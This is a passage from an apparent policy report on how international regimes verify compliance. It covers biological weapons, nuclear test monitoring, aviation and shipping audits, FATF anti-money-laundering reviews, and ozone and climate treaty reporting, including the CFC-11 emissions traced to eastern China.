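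The Soviet Union helped write the convention and was one of its three official custodians, together with the United States and Britain. It expanded its biological weapons programme at about the time it joined. Much of the work took place under Biopreparat, an organisation that appeared to make vaccines and medicines. Biopreparat and the military laboratories together employed tens of thousands of people.

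In April 1979, anthrax spores escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. The United States suspected a leak and asked for an explanation, but it had no right to inspect the site, and some American scientists found the Soviet account plausible. After the Soviet Union collapsed, American and Russian researchers mapped where the victims had been on the day of the leak and found that most had been in a narrow strip downwind of the plant.

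Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, defected to Britain in 1989 and described the Soviet biological weapons programme. The British and American governments raised it privately with the Soviet government, and in January 1991 their experts toured four of its sites. President Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that the programme had existed. That September the British, American and Russian governments agreed to visit one another's non-military biological sites, but the visits petered out within a few years. Russia has never opened its main military biological laboratories to outsiders.

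### The protocol of 2001

From 1995 the convention's members negotiated a protocol to create an international inspectorate. Under the 2001 draft, states would have declared their most relevant laboratories and vaccine plants, and inspectors would have visited some of them, chosen at random. Members could also have asked for an investigation if they suspected a breach. On 25 July 2001 the United States rejected the draft and said no amount of rewriting would make it acceptable.

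American officials argued that the protocol would not catch cheats. A weapons programme can use the same equipment as a vaccine plant, and a government can grow a large stock of bacteria from a tiny sample, so inspectors would have no set quantity to look for, as the IAEA does with 8 kg of plutonium. Inspectors might also learn the secrets of drug companies and of American biodefence research.

European governments that supported the protocol thought that some transparency was better than none. The American objection is strong for a small programme in an ordinary laboratory, but much weaker for one as big as the Soviet Union's, which would have had to explain its production plants and thousands of staff. In September 2001 the public learned that US agencies had been running secret biodefence projects that would have been awkward to show to visitors, including one that had built copies of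 a Soviet germ bomblet. That December the United States proposed ending the negotiators' mandate, and members did not put verification back on the agenda until 2022.

The Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectorate, only a support unit in Geneva that organises meetings and collects the yearly reports. Members decided in 2006 to create the unit with three staff, and they approved a fourth post in 2022. Negotiators have since agreed in draft to expand its role, but CBW Events (2026) reported in February that they had left the number of new staff blank.

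The latest negotiations began after the 2022 conference. By the end of August 2026, delegations had agreed on 93.5 per cent of a draft report, at least informally, according to CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026). The talks are further from success than this figure suggests, because the working group decides by consensus and a single government can block agreement. Iran and Russia had raised objections at recent sessions, and the United States questioned language about "legally binding" verification. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026) describes another long-running dispute, between states that want easier access to biological materials and technology and states that want to keep their right to refuse exports.

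The group scheduled its last session for 7–11 December 2026, before a review conference in 2027. The Italian ambassador Leonardo Bencini warned in August that without an agreement the process "risks imploding". If the delegations agree, the draft would set up one body for scientific advice, another for international cooperation, and a new working group to continue discussing verification, but it would not create an inspectorate.

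### When trust collapsed

New START lost its checks quickly because they were reciprocal. The United States would not let Russian inspectors into its bases while Russia kept Americans out, so one government's refusal ended inspections for both. Satellite monitoring continued because it required no permission, but it could not replace the warhead counts.

The Biological Weapons Convention has no inspection system, which has also been a problem for states that say they are innocent. In 2022 Russia accused the United States of running a military biological programme in Ukraine. The United States and Ukraine denied it, but no standing inspectorate could visit the laboratories and report what was there. Russia asked the Security Council to investigate. Only China voted with Russia, while the United States, Britain and France voted against and the other ten members abstained, and Russia continued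 to make the accusation after the vote.

The test-ban monitoring network has kept running even though Russia withdrew its ratification and Trump threatened to test. The stations are spread around the world, so no one government can shut the network down, and many countries also use the data for earthquake and tsunami warnings. A lack of money may be a more immediate threat than politics. *EU urges nuclear ban treaty ratifications as financial pressure mounts on inspections* (Brussels Times, August 2026) reported that funding problems were endangering the monitoring.

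The network can also detect a large explosion without the cooperation of the government responsible, because the shock crosses borders. It detected every test announced by North Korea, which never signed the treaty and hosts none of the stations. Andersson Sundén and colleagues propose a similar monitoring network for AI, but a training run sends no comparable signal abroad, so such a network would depend much more on data that governments and companies chose to provide.

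## International audits of national regulators in aviation, shipping and finance

The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency, audits the government offices that inspect airlines rather than inspecting airlines itself. The International Maritime Organization (IMO) audits the governments that register ships. The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), a group of governments, has its members evaluate one another's controls on money laundering.

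National authorities license and police the firms in all three industries, and none of the three international bodies can fine a company or shut one down. If a government polices its firms badly, other governments can keep its airlines out, detain its ships or make it harder for its banks to do business abroad. *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) uses this arrangement, which is close to jurisdictional certification, as the model for a proposed International AI Organization.

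The central body can stay small even when the industry is large. ICAO had just over 110 safety auditors on its roster in mid-2026 (ICAO, *USOAP Insight*, 2026), while airlines made about 38 million flights in 2025.

### How ICAO audits a government

The Chicago Convention of 1944 requires each member to recognise the airworthiness certificates and pilots' licences that other members issue, as long as the issuing state applies at least ICAO's minimum standards. A Kenyan airline can therefore fly to Paris without French officials certifying its aircraft again, but its passengers depend on the Kenyan regulator having certified them properly. ICAO began auditing its members systematically in 1999, seven years after the United States set up its own programme for assessing foreign regulators. By January 2025 ICAO had audited 187 of its 193 members.

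Before an audit, the government enters information about its aviation system on an ICAO website. ICAO uses this to decide how many auditors to send and for how long. The team then works through a standard set of questions in eight areas, including legislation, pilot licensing, airworthiness, air traffic services and accident investigation. The questions cover eight "critical elements" of safety oversight. Five concern what the state has set up: its basic aviation law, detailed regulations, a regulator, qualified staff and technical guidance. The other three cover how the regulator issues licences and certificates, monitors their holders and gets safety problems fixed.

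ICAO calls the resulting score *effective implementation* (EI):

EI = (satisfactory questions ÷ applicable questions) × 100

If 600 questions apply to a country and its answers to 420 are satisfactory, it scores 70 per cent. Every question has the same weight, so a missing manual lowers the score as much as a failure to follow up a known danger. A country can therefore score fairly well by having good paperwork. The worldwide average was 69 per cent in 2025. ICAO found the greatest weaknesses in resolving safety problems that regulators already knew about, keeping enough qualified technical staff, and carrying out surveillance and inspections. The first and last of these are among the three elements that concern what the regulator does.

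After the audit, the government draws up a plan to correct its failings. ICAO can check some corrections from documents, but it sends a team back to check others. Nigeria scored 70.12 per cent in an audit in August and September 2023, according to allAfrica's *Nigeria* (2026). A follow-up team spent eight days there in April 2026, and the score rose to 91.45 per cent, according to LogistAfrica's *Nigeria*. The improvement may well be real, but a follow-up visit checks whether the government has fixed the problems from the last audit, so it is a poor way to find problems that have arisen since.

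ICAO declares a *significant safety concern* when a government lets an airline or airport keep using an approval without meeting the minimum requirements, and this creates an immediate risk to international flights. It sends the technical details to all its members, who can decide what to do about that country's airlines. Zimbabwe resolved a concern about its air navigation services in August 2026, according to ATCNews' *Zimbabwe successfully resolves its International Civil Aviation Organization Significant Safety Concerns (SSC)* (2026). ICAO refers passengers to the travel advice of national and regional authorities and does not tell them which airlines to avoid.

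ICAO is slow to re-audit states. It carried out 20 audits and other checks in 2025 and postponed seven. It recorded 2,862 findings that year and closed 985. At 20 a year, it would need more than nine years to return to all 187 states, even if all 20 were full audits. Some published scores are therefore old. Serkan Simitcioglu, who became deputy director of ICAO's monitoring work in February 2026, has said there is a "clear need" to consider setting time limits on audit results.

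### Country ratings and banned airlines

ICAO leaves governments to act on its findings, and the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) also assesses foreign regulators itself. According to the FAA's *International Aviation Safety Assessment (IASA) Program*, a small team that includes safety inspectors and a lawyer typically spends one week with the foreign regulator, using a checklist based on ICAO's eight elements. A country gets Category 1 if it meets the standards on all eight and Category 2 if it fails on any of them.

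Airlines from a Category 2 country can keep their existing services to the United States but cannot start new ones. They also cannot enter into new *codeshares*, in which two airlines sell seats on the same flight. The United States can impose these limits because the Chicago Convention lets a state refuse permission for scheduled flights into its territory, and American air transport agreements let either side restrict the other's airlines on safety grounds.

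Thailand and Mexico both lost the FAA's Category 1 rating and got it back, but Thailand took much longer. According to Airport Technology, ICAO gave Thailand a red flag, its public sign of a significant safety concern, on 18 June 2015. The FAA downgraded the country later that year because its regulator had too few technical officers and had problems certifying airlines to carry hazardous goods. Thailand resolved ICAO's concern in 2017, according to *US reinstates Thailand's top aviation safety rating* (Shepardson, 2025), but did not regain Category 1 until April 2025. The Thai regulator, CAAT, says in *Thailand Regains FAA Category 1 Status After Nearly a Decade* that the final reassessment alone produced 36 findings to correct.

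Thailand had little to lose in the American market. Thai Airways had ended its loss-making flights to the United States shortly before the downgrade and had no immediate plans to resume them when Thailand regained its higher rating, according to ch-aviation. The downgrade may have done more harm elsewhere, since South Korea and some other countries follow the American rating, according to The Pattaya News' *Thailands Aviation Safety Rating Upgraded to Category 1 by FAA* (2025).

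Mexico lost its Category 1 rating in May 2021 and regained it in September 2023. During that time, Mexican airlines could not add routes to the United States, by far their most important foreign market, even as travel was recovering from the pandemic. Two cases are too few to establish a rule, but they fit the idea that a rating works best on a country whose airlines badly want access to the market.

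A good ICAO score does not guarantee access. In July 2026, three months after ICAO's visit, Nigeria's regulator was still preparing for an FAA reassessment and discussing an airline's plan to fly to New York, according to NCAA's *NIGERIA READY FOR FAA CATEGORY 1 REASSESSMENT* (2026).

The European Union has published a list of banned airlines since 2006. The European Commission decides which airlines to include, with advice from each member state's aviation experts. In June 2026 the list had 154 airlines, according to Le360's *Air Express Algeria banned from European airspace over safety concerns*. The EU had banned 126 of them because it did not trust the regulators of the 16 countries that certified them. Another 22 were Russian, and six were individual airlines from other countries.

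*These are all the carriers banned from flying in Europe* (Suleiman, 2026) lists the 16 countries under the ban, which include Nepal, Libya, Tanzania and Armenia. The ban covers every airline from 15 of them, so even a careful airline is barred because of its government's failings. Only Angola has exceptions, with two airlines permitted to fly to Europe.

Travellers add to the pressure. In an EU survey, only 8 per cent of people said they would go ahead and book with an airline on the list, according to the European Commission's *Commission updates EU Air Safety List* (2026). (Only 12 per cent check the list before flying, so many would never find out.)

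The ban can also last for decades. Kyrgyzstan's airlines were on the list from 2006 until June 2026, when the Commission removed them in recognition of the country's progress. *Kyrgyz Airlines See EU Flight Ban Lifted After Two Decades* (The Times of Central Asia, 2026) explains that each airline still needs EU approval before it can start regular flights. During the ban, Kyrgyz airlines could still fly to Russia and other nearby markets, which probably made reform less urgent. The EU listed Russian airlines in April 2022, after Russia let them fly hundreds of foreign-owned aircraft without valid certificates. This put no further pressure on Russia, because the EU had already closed its airspace to those airlines over the invasion of Ukraine.

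### The Boeing 737 MAX

Other countries also rely on the FAA to certify the designs of American airliners. Their regulators have usually accepted most of the FAA's findings after a more limited review of their own. Few countries have enough engineers to repeat the work.

The FAA, in turn, relies on the manufacturer. It authorises some of Boeing's employees to approve parts of a design on its behalf, while Boeing continues to pay them. The FAA at first kept some of the certification work on the 737 MAX, but by late 2016 it had delegated most of it to Boeing.

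The aircraft had new software, the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which pushed the nose down if a sensor showed the nose was too high. MCAS used one sensor at a time, so a single faulty reading could set it off. During development Boeing made the software much more powerful, but key FAA staff did not know about the change. Boeing also got the FAA to agree to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual.

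On 29 October 2018, a 737 MAX belonging to the Indonesian airline Lion Air crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board. The plane's MCAS software had repeatedly pushed the nose down because of a false sensor reading. On 10 March 2019, an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed after a similar failure, killing 157 people.

The FAA invited nine foreign aviation authorities and NASA to join a review of the Boeing 737 MAX's certification. Their report of October 2019 found that the FAA had not known enough about MCAS to assess it properly, and saw signs of undue pressure on the Boeing staff acting for the regulator. A US House of Representatives committee reached similar conclusions in 2020. It cited an internal Boeing survey from 2016 in which 39 per cent of the authorised employees who replied said they had felt such pressure.

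An ICAO audit probably would not have found the flaw, because auditors do not re-examine aircraft designs. They check whether a regulator has laws, procedures and trained staff, and the FAA had more of these than almost any other regulator.

Foreign regulators reacted faster than the FAA to the second crash. China grounded the MAX the next day, and Britain and the European Union closed their airspace to it the day after that. The FAA still said it had no basis for a grounding, but it ordered one on 13 March. It let the aircraft fly again in November 2020. The European regulator, which had insisted on its own review and test flights, waited until January 2021. Chinese airlines did not resume passenger flights with the aircraft until January 2023.

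The other governments could act because they had kept the right to close their airspace, and because China and the EU had regulators with the expertise to disagree with the FAA. But they used that right only after 346 people had died. Accepting another country's certificate saves a great deal of work, but it can also spread one regulator's mistake to every country that relied on that regulator.

### Who checks a ship

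Every merchant ship has a *flag state*, the country that registers it. International law makes that country responsible for the ship's condition and crew, but the owner can choose where to register. A Greek company can register a tanker in Liberia even if the ship never goes there. Registries earn fees from shipowners, so a strict registry risks losing customers to laxer ones.

Flag states usually leave the technical checks to *classification societies*, private organisations such as Lloyd's Register and DNV that survey ships and issue safety certificates on the state's behalf. The shipowner pays for the survey and can switch to another society. This creates a conflict of interest, though a milder one than at Boeing, where the manufacturer's own employees did the checking.

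The International Maritime Organization (IMO) sets the safety and pollution rules for shipping. Since 2016 its members have had to accept an audit, which the IMO planned to repeat every seven years. Auditors from other member states examine whether the government has put the IMO's conventions into national law, supervises the classification societies it uses to inspect ships, and investigates accidents. The IMO does not publish a ranking, and it cannot suspend a poorly run ship registry.

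However, ships have to enter ports, where local authorities can inspect them whatever their flag. In 1982 the maritime authorities of 14 European countries signed the Paris Memorandum of Understanding (Paris MoU), a non-treaty agreement to coordinate these inspections and share the results. It now has 28 members, including Canada. Russia has been suspended since May 2022.

An inspector first checks the ship's certificates and general condition, and looks more closely if something seems wrong. If the ship is unsafe, the port authority detains it until the owner fixes the problem. Detention costs the owner money every day, so it is an effective penalty without a court case. A ship with repeated detentions can lose access to every port in the region.

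Paris MoU's *Port State Control* (2026) reports 16,474 inspections in 2025. Inspectors found deficiencies in 60 per cent of them and detained the ship in 688, or 4.18 per cent, up from about 3 per cent in 2019. Members could not trace the increase to any single type of problem. Fire safety remained the largest source of deficiencies. Members also banned 19 ships, up from 15 in 2024.

### Ranking the flags

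The Paris MoU also ranks flag states, using three years of results for every flag with at least 30 inspections. Its yardstick is a detention rate of 7 per cent. To allow for chance, it sets a margin around the number of detentions that this rate would produce:

limits = 0.07N ± (0.5 + 1.645 × √(N × 0.07 × 0.93))

where N is the number of inspections. A flag at or below the lower limit goes on the white list, one above the upper limit goes on the black list, and the rest are grey. These are examples from 2023–25:

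| Flag | Inspections | Detentions | Detention rate | Lower limit | Upper limit | List |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Norway | 1,742 | 23 | 1.3% | 104 | 140 | White |
| Panama | 5,731 | 338 | 5.9% | 369 | 433 | White |
| Sierra Leone | 172 | 10 | 5.8% | 6 | 18 | Grey |
| Cameroon | 138 | 44 | 31.9% | 4 | 15 | Black |

Panama and Sierra Leone have almost the same detention rate but are on different lists. Panama's 5,731 inspections leave little doubt that its true rate is below 7 per cent, while Sierra Leone's 172 are too few to show this. The method is statistically sound, but the 7 per cent threshold is lenient. Panama is on the white list even though inspectors detain its ships more often than the average ship. The members plan to introduce a new method in July 2027.

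In the latest ranking, 40 flags are white, 19 are grey and 10 are black. The black-listed flags accounted for about 5 per cent of inspections in 2023–25 but about 20 per cent of detentions, so the ranking helps inspectors decide which ships to board. A low-risk ship can go two or three years between routine inspections, while a high-risk ship is due for one every five or six months. Shipowners therefore save time by choosing a better-ranked flag, which gives registries a commercial reason to improve.

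A flag state's ships can qualify as low-risk only if the state is on the white list and shows that it has had an IMO audit. This gives the audit some commercial value, but the rule requires only that the audit took place, whatever the result. All 40 white-listed flags met the audit requirement in 2026.

The Paris MoU also grades the classification societies. Its latest report rates 11 as high-performing, 18 as medium and 3 as low. But inspectors attributed more of the serious deficiencies to the societies' work than in earlier years, and the Paris MoU concluded that some societies' quality had declined.

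### Ships that stay out of port

Port inspections cover only ships that come into port. The Paris MoU warns that substandard ships now pass through its members' coastal waters without stopping, which puts them outside the inspection system. Many belong to the "shadow fleet" of old tankers that carry oil for Russia and other countries under sanctions.

Some of these ships also use false flags. The owner shows a certificate naming a country that never registered the ship, or one from a fake registry with a convincing website. No government is then responsible for the ship, and it may have no valid insurance if it leaks oil. A warship's crew may board a vessel on the high seas if they have good reason to suspect that it has no nationality. In September 2025 the French navy boarded the tanker Boracay off western France because of doubts about its flag. Boarding a ship at sea costs far more than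 sending an inspector to the quay, and governments rarely do it.

A ship can also move to another region. Eight other regional agreements and the US Coast Guard run similar inspection systems, with varying results. Authorities in the Asia-Pacific region made a record 35,546 inspections in 2025 and their detention rate fell, according to the Tokyo MOU's *Annual Report on Port State Control in the Asia-Pacific Region 2025*. The Black Sea's rate rose to 9.07 per cent, according to IIMS's *Black Sea MoU publishes Port State Control Annual Report 2025*. The rise might reflect worse ships, stricter inspectors or better targeting, so the rates alone can't show which region is safest, but they do show why the regional groups have begun to share more information about fraudulent certificates.

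### Laws on paper and results in finance

The Group of Seven created the Financial Action Task Force (FATF) in 1989 to fight money laundering, and it later took on terrorist financing. It has no founding treaty, and its 40 Recommendations are not legally binding. It has about 40 members, and nine associated regional bodies extend its system to more than 200 countries and territories. Governments turn the recommendations into national law, and their supervisors make banks follow that law. A bank must, for example, identify its customers and report suspicious payments.

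Officials from other countries carry out the evaluations. They study the country's laws, then spend two or three weeks there interviewing regulators, police, prosecutors and banks. The government can comment on the draft report. Members discuss it at a full meeting, agree on the ratings and publish the result. The process takes up to 18 months.

The evaluators give two sets of ratings. *Technical compliance* measures whether the country has the laws and institutions that each of the 40 Recommendations requires. *Effectiveness* measures whether they work, across 11 desired outcomes. A law against money laundering counts towards technical compliance, but to rate effectiveness, evaluators look for investigations, convictions and confiscated money, and check whether these match the country's main risks. The FATF added the effectiveness ratings in its 2013 methodology because earlier rounds of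 evaluation had concentrated on laws, and some countries with good laws hardly used them.

Countries score much better on technical compliance than on effectiveness. The FATF's *Report on the State of Effectiveness and Compliance with the FATF Standards* (2022) found satisfactory technical compliance in 76 per cent of countries, up from 36 per cent in 2012. But of the 120 countries assessed for effectiveness, 97 per cent had only low or moderate marks for preventing money laundering through banks and other private businesses. Only 9 per cent were effective at making sure authorities could find out who really owned a company.

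A parliament can change a law in a few months, but training investigators and winning cases takes years, so some gap between laws and results is to be expected. Governments can also pass the laws mainly to satisfy the evaluators. Ronald Pol's *Anti-money laundering: The world's least effective policy experiment?* (2020) estimates that the anti-money-laundering system as a whole intercepts about 0.1 per cent of criminal funds. The figure is very rough, because nobody knows how much criminal money there is, and it leaves out any crime that the rules deter. Still, the FATF's own effectiveness ratings give little reason to think the true figure is high.

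### The grey list

The FATF publishes two lists three times a year. The *black list* has recently held only North Korea, Iran and Myanmar, and the FATF asks its members to apply special precautions or countermeasures against them. Countries on the *grey list* have serious weaknesses but have agreed to a plan to fix them.

The FATF reviews countries whose marks are bad enough. In the evaluation round that began in 2014, for example, low or moderate marks on nine of the 11 outcomes triggered a review if at least two were low. The country then normally had a year to improve before the FATF decided whether to list it. To get off the list, a country must complete its action plan and let a team visit to check. Pakistan was on the grey list from June 2018 to October 2022 and had to complete 34 actions under two plans.

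Although the FATF does not tell banks to stop dealing with grey-listed countries, banks often become more cautious because every payment may need extra checks and a mistake can bring a large fine from their own regulator. The EU also uses the FATF's lists to draw up its own list of high-risk countries, and EU banks must apply stricter checks to business with those countries.

Several studies have tried to measure the effect of grey-listing. *The Impact of Gray-Listing on Capital Flows* (2021), an International Monetary Fund working paper by Mizuho Kida and Simon Paetzold, used data on 89 emerging and developing countries from 2000 to 2017. It estimated that grey-listing reduced foreign capital inflows by an average of 7.6 per cent of a country's GDP. Part of this very large effect may reflect other troubles that listed countries had at the time, although Kida and Paetzold tried to control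 for these.

Matthew Collin, Samantha Cook and Kimmo Soramäki found in *The Impact of Anti-Money Laundering Regulation on Payment Flows* (2016) that listed countries received up to 10 per cent fewer cross-border bank payments, but the number they sent did not change. The two studies measure different things, so they do not contradict each other. Together they make it likely that listing does some economic harm, though the size of that harm remains uncertain.

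There is better evidence that listing changes laws. Julia Morse, a political scientist, found in *Blacklists, Market Enforcement, and the Global Regime to Combat Terrorist Financing* (2019) that listed countries were more likely to make terrorist financing a crime as the FATF requires. She attributes this largely to pressure from banks and investors. However, she measured whether countries adopted laws, and the effectiveness marks show that adopting laws may do little to ensure that they work.

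Some governments have used the FATF's demands for their own ends. In December 2020 Turkey passed a law that it presented as a response to its FATF evaluation. The law increased the interior ministry's power to audit charities and suspend their staff, and human rights groups said the government would use it against critics. The FATF still grey-listed Turkey in October 2021, partly because it wanted a more targeted approach to charities. It took Turkey off the list in June 2024.

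The evaluations are also infrequent. The round that began in 2014 took about a decade, and the FATF wants to complete the next one, which started in 2024, in six years. Countries report on their progress between evaluations, but these reports have mostly covered changes in the law, so a country's effectiveness rating could stay the same for ten years even if its banks and criminals changed a great deal. Under the new rules, countries normally have three years to act on the most important recommendations from their evaluation.

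### Countries too important to shut out

Closing a market to a country puts pressure on it only if others can do without its trade. The FATF suspended Russia's membership in February 2023, but its members could not agree to blacklist Russia, despite Ukraine's repeated requests. Some members traded extensively with Russia and would have had to take precautions against it.

The United States is even harder to punish. In 2016, the FATF gave it the lowest possible mark for preventing criminals from hiding behind companies, because people could set up an American company without telling the government who owned it. But the United States did well enough on other subjects to avoid a review for the grey list. Even if the FATF had listed it, few foreign banks could have stopped using dollars.

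The US Congress passed a law in 2021 requiring companies to report their owners, and in 2024 the FATF raised the US rating on the relevant recommendation. In March 2025 the Treasury exempted all companies formed in the United States from the requirement.

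## National reporting and international review in the ozone and climate treaties

FATF evaluators have to judge whether a country's laws work in practice, whereas compliance with the Montreal Protocol of 1987 can mostly be checked with arithmetic. The protocol is phasing out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. Each government reports how much of each chemical its country produced, imported and exported, and the total must stay within the country's limit. The Paris Agreement of 2015 also relies on national reports, but each country sets its own climate target, and no treaty body can penalise it for missing the target.

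### Licences, figures and a fund

The Montreal Protocol limits what a country produces and also what it consumes, which the treaty defines as

consumption = production + imports − exports

A country that makes 500 tonnes of a gas, imports 200 and exports 300 counts as having consumed 400 tonnes, even if some of it is still in a warehouse. Counting this way makes the government's job easier, because officials can watch a few factories and the border instead of every workshop that uses the gas.

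A national ozone office usually does this work. It licenses imports and exports, divides the year's quota among companies and relies on customs officers to stop unlicensed shipments. By 30 September the government must send the previous year's totals to the Ozone Secretariat, a UN office in Nairobi, which compares them with the country's limits. The secretariat can also compare one country's exports with another's imports, but it has no inspectors to check what a factory made.

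If a country exceeds its limit or fails to report, the case goes to the Implementation Committee, which consists of ten member governments. The committee asks for an explanation and usually works out a plan with yearly targets. The full meeting of members makes the final decision and can issue a caution or suspend the country's rights under the treaty. In 1995 Russia told the other members that it would miss the 1996 deadline for ending production of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs). The members restricted Russia's exports, and donors helped pay to close its plants, which stopped making CFCs at the end of 2000.

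Poorer countries got later deadlines, and since 1991 the Multilateral Fund has paid their extra costs of switching to other chemicals. It also helps pay for their ozone offices, so a government that stops cooperating may lose money. Members may not trade the controlled chemicals with countries outside the treaty, which gave importers and exporters of those chemicals a reason to want their governments to join. By 2009 every country in the UN had joined.

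### The CFC-11 that nobody reported

Manufacturers used the gas CFC-11 to make insulating foam. Developing countries had to stop producing it by 2010, and total reported production worldwide had been close to zero since 2006. Old foam and refrigerators leak CFC-11 for decades, so scientists expected emissions to decline slowly.

They can estimate the world's emissions from the amount of gas in the air:

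emissions = change in the amount in the air + amount destroyed

The air holds about 5.5 million tonnes of CFC-11, and sunlight in the upper atmosphere destroys about 100,000 tonnes of it a year. If the amount in the air falls by 45,000 tonnes in a year, the world must have emitted about 55,000 tonnes.

Montzka, Dutton and colleagues (2018) reported in *An unexpected and persistent increase in global emissions of ozone-depleting CFC-11* that the decline in atmospheric CFC-11 had slowed by about half after 2012. They calculated that annual emissions had risen by 13,000 tonnes, give or take 5,000, or about a quarter. But a change in high-altitude winds could also have slowed the decline by carrying less CFC-11 to the heights where sunlight destroys it. Using more detailed models, they found that the true rise in emissions might be as little as half their first estimate.

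Two other measurements supported the idea of new emissions. The difference in CFC-11 concentration between the Northern and Southern Hemispheres had grown by 50 per cent, which suggested a source in the north. At Mauna Loa in Hawaii, CFC-11 had begun to rise and fall with other industrial pollutants. Montzka and his colleagues thought that somebody was probably making the gas again, because leaks from old products could not easily explain such a sudden rise in emissions.

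The Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, then looked into China's foam industry and found widespread illegal use of CFC-11, according to its *New atmospheric study pinpoints large-scale CFC-11 emissions in eastern China*.

*Increase in CFC-11 emissions from eastern China based on atmospheric observations* (Rigby, Park and colleagues, 2019) used measurements from two monitoring stations downwind of China, at Gosan in South Korea and Hateruma in Japan. Both recorded spikes of CFC-11 when polluted air passed over, and the spikes had grown since 2012. The researchers used weather data to simulate where the air had come from, then worked out how much gas each area must have released to produce the readings. They estimated that eastern China emitted about 7,000 (±3,000) tonnes a year more in 2014–17 than in 2008–12. Most of the increase came from around Shandong and Hebei provinces.

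The increase traced to China accounted for at least 40 to 60 per cent of the global rise in emissions. Signals at stations in Europe, North America and Australia were consistent with falling emissions, according to Science News' *Emissions of a banned ozone-destroying chemical have been traced to China*. Nobody knew where the rest of the increase came from, and the uncertainty in the Chinese and global estimates made it unclear whether much remained to be explained. Large parts of the world had no station close enough to trace regional emissions.

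### Closing the factories

Chinese authorities had found and closed some illegal production plants by the time the 2019 study came out, according to The Conversation (2019). In 2020 a court in Zhejiang province fined a foam company for using CFC-11 and sent its manager to prison.

By then emissions had already fallen. In *A decline in emissions of CFC-11 and related chemicals from eastern China*, Park, Western and colleagues (2021) estimated the region's 2019 emissions at 5,000 tonnes, plus or minus 1,000. This was about 10,000 tonnes below the yearly average for 2014–17 and also below the 7,200 tonnes a year emitted in 2008–12. Global emissions also dropped sharply in 2019.

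Enforcement probably explains much of the fall, but the timing leaves some doubt. Emissions of two related chemicals, including one used to make CFC-11, fell one to two years before emissions of CFC-11. Some illegal production may therefore have stopped before the scientists published anything, perhaps because of earlier raids or for commercial reasons.

The treaty's reporting system had missed all of this. The illegal producers had not applied for licences, so their output never entered China's figures, and the secretariat could not detect it from those figures. The Multilateral Fund had agreed in 1999 to pay China $150 million to close its CFC plants, but auditors could check closures only at the plants they knew about. The monitoring stations belonged to scientific research networks, not to the treaty. Even with them, the public learned of the rise only about five years after it began,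 and of its main source a year after that.

Once the source was known, only the Chinese state could search the factories, seize the gas and prosecute the owners. The other members asked for more research and pressed China for information, but never formally found it in breach. As far as anyone knows, companies were breaking the rule and the central government wanted them to stop. If the government had been running the factories itself, the same measurements would still have revealed the violation, but nobody outside China could have shut the factories down.

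EFCTC, a European trade body for fluorocarbon makers, said in 2018 that the extra emissions had added only about 1 per cent to the chlorine in the stratosphere. The damage does seem to have been small, partly because the emissions stopped. But foam made with the illegal gas is still in buildings and will leak for decades.

### Reviews without penalties

Countries in the Paris Agreement publish a climate target, called a *nationally determined contribution*, and submit a *biennial transparency report* every two years. The report covers the country's greenhouse gas emissions, its progress towards the target and, for richer countries, the climate aid they have given. Officials calculate most of the emissions instead of measuring them. For instance, they multiply the tonnes of coal burned by a standard figure for emissions per tonne.

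A team of experts nominated by governments then spends a week reviewing the report. The experts may visit the country or work together in one place, often Bonn, where the UN climate secretariat (UNFCCC) is based. They check whether the report follows the rules and recommend improvements, but they are not allowed to say whether the country's target is ambitious enough.

Reviewers do not always assess a country's progress towards its targets. Some countries make a target conditional on something else, such as foreign aid. UNFCCC's *Conclusions from the 3rd meeting of lead reviewers of biennial transparency reports* (2026) advise reviewers not to judge whether such conditions have been met. The country decides that itself, and if it says they have not been met, the reviewers do not assess progress towards the target unless the country asks them to.

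After the review, other governments can question the country in a public session. The agreement also has a compliance committee, which must be "non-punitive". If a country fails to submit a report, the committee can take up the case, offer help and publish its findings. It needs the country's consent to act on a report that has "significant and persistent inconsistencies" with the rules, and in May 2026 it was still working out what that phrase meant.

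In July 2026 the committee found that 105 countries had met the mandatory reporting requirements, according to UNFCCC's *Paris Agreement Implementation and Compliance Committee* (2026). C2ES (2026), an American climate policy institute, counted about 59 compliance cases still pending in August. Late reports can have a commercial cost because the agreement's carbon-trading system depends on them. Carbon Pulse's *Article 6 observers alarmed as missing BTRs delay corresponding adjustment* (2026) reported that market observers were concerned about the delays.

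### The queue for review

The first biennial reports under the Paris Agreement were due on 31 December 2024. Of the agreement's 195 members at the time, 88 submitted one by then, according to UNFCCC's *BTR review newsletter* (2025). The least developed countries and small island states may report when they choose, so not all the others were late. By the end of September 2025, the secretariat had received 110 reports. Experts had finished the review week for 40 of them, but only 11 of the resulting review reports had come out.

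By 11 June 2026 the secretariat had received 133 reports, and experts had reviewed 82 of them. These figures and those in the table come from a presentation by Alma Jean, who leads the secretariat's review planning (Jean, 2026, *TER implementation and outlook*). The table's figure for 2026 combines 32 completed reviews with 30 scheduled ones, and the plan for 2027 is tentative.

| Year | Reviews | Reviews with a visit to the country |
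| --- | --- | --- |
| 2024 | 3 | 3 |
| 2025 | 47 | 40 |
| 2026 | 62 | 42 |
| 2027 | 80 | 10 |

So 18 months after the deadline, 51 reports were still waiting for a review. It is less clear that a shortage of reviewers caused the backlog. In 2019 the Greenhouse Gas Management Institute, which trains people in emissions accounting, estimated that the new system would need about three times as many experts, and a shortage did appear. The newsletter says a growing number of experts from developed countries had turned down invitations because they lacked funding or time. It says this made it harder to assemble teams with the required mix of people, but it doesn't say this delayed reviews.

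Jean comes closer to linking the shortage with delay. She says that countries must release their experts for the whole review to maintain "quality and timeliness". The experts have jobs at home, and the work continues for weeks before and after the review. Money was also short, and the secretariat's plans for the rest of 2026 and for 2027 depended on extra contributions.

The countries under review caused some of the delay by submitting 45 of the 133 reports late. Many developing countries rely on a few trained officials and on foreign consultants to write their reports, according to UNFCCC's *Experience and challenges related to implementing Article 13 of the Paris Agreement* (2026). The lack of reviewers probably lengthened the queue, but the published figures do not show by how much.

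The review workload is limited because it depends on the number of countries, not on how many factories or power stations they have. If 133 countries report every two years, reviewers need to review about 67 reports a year to keep up. If all members report, they need to review more than 95. The 62 reviews planned for 2026 would fall short of both figures, while 80 a year would be enough for 133 countries but not for all members.

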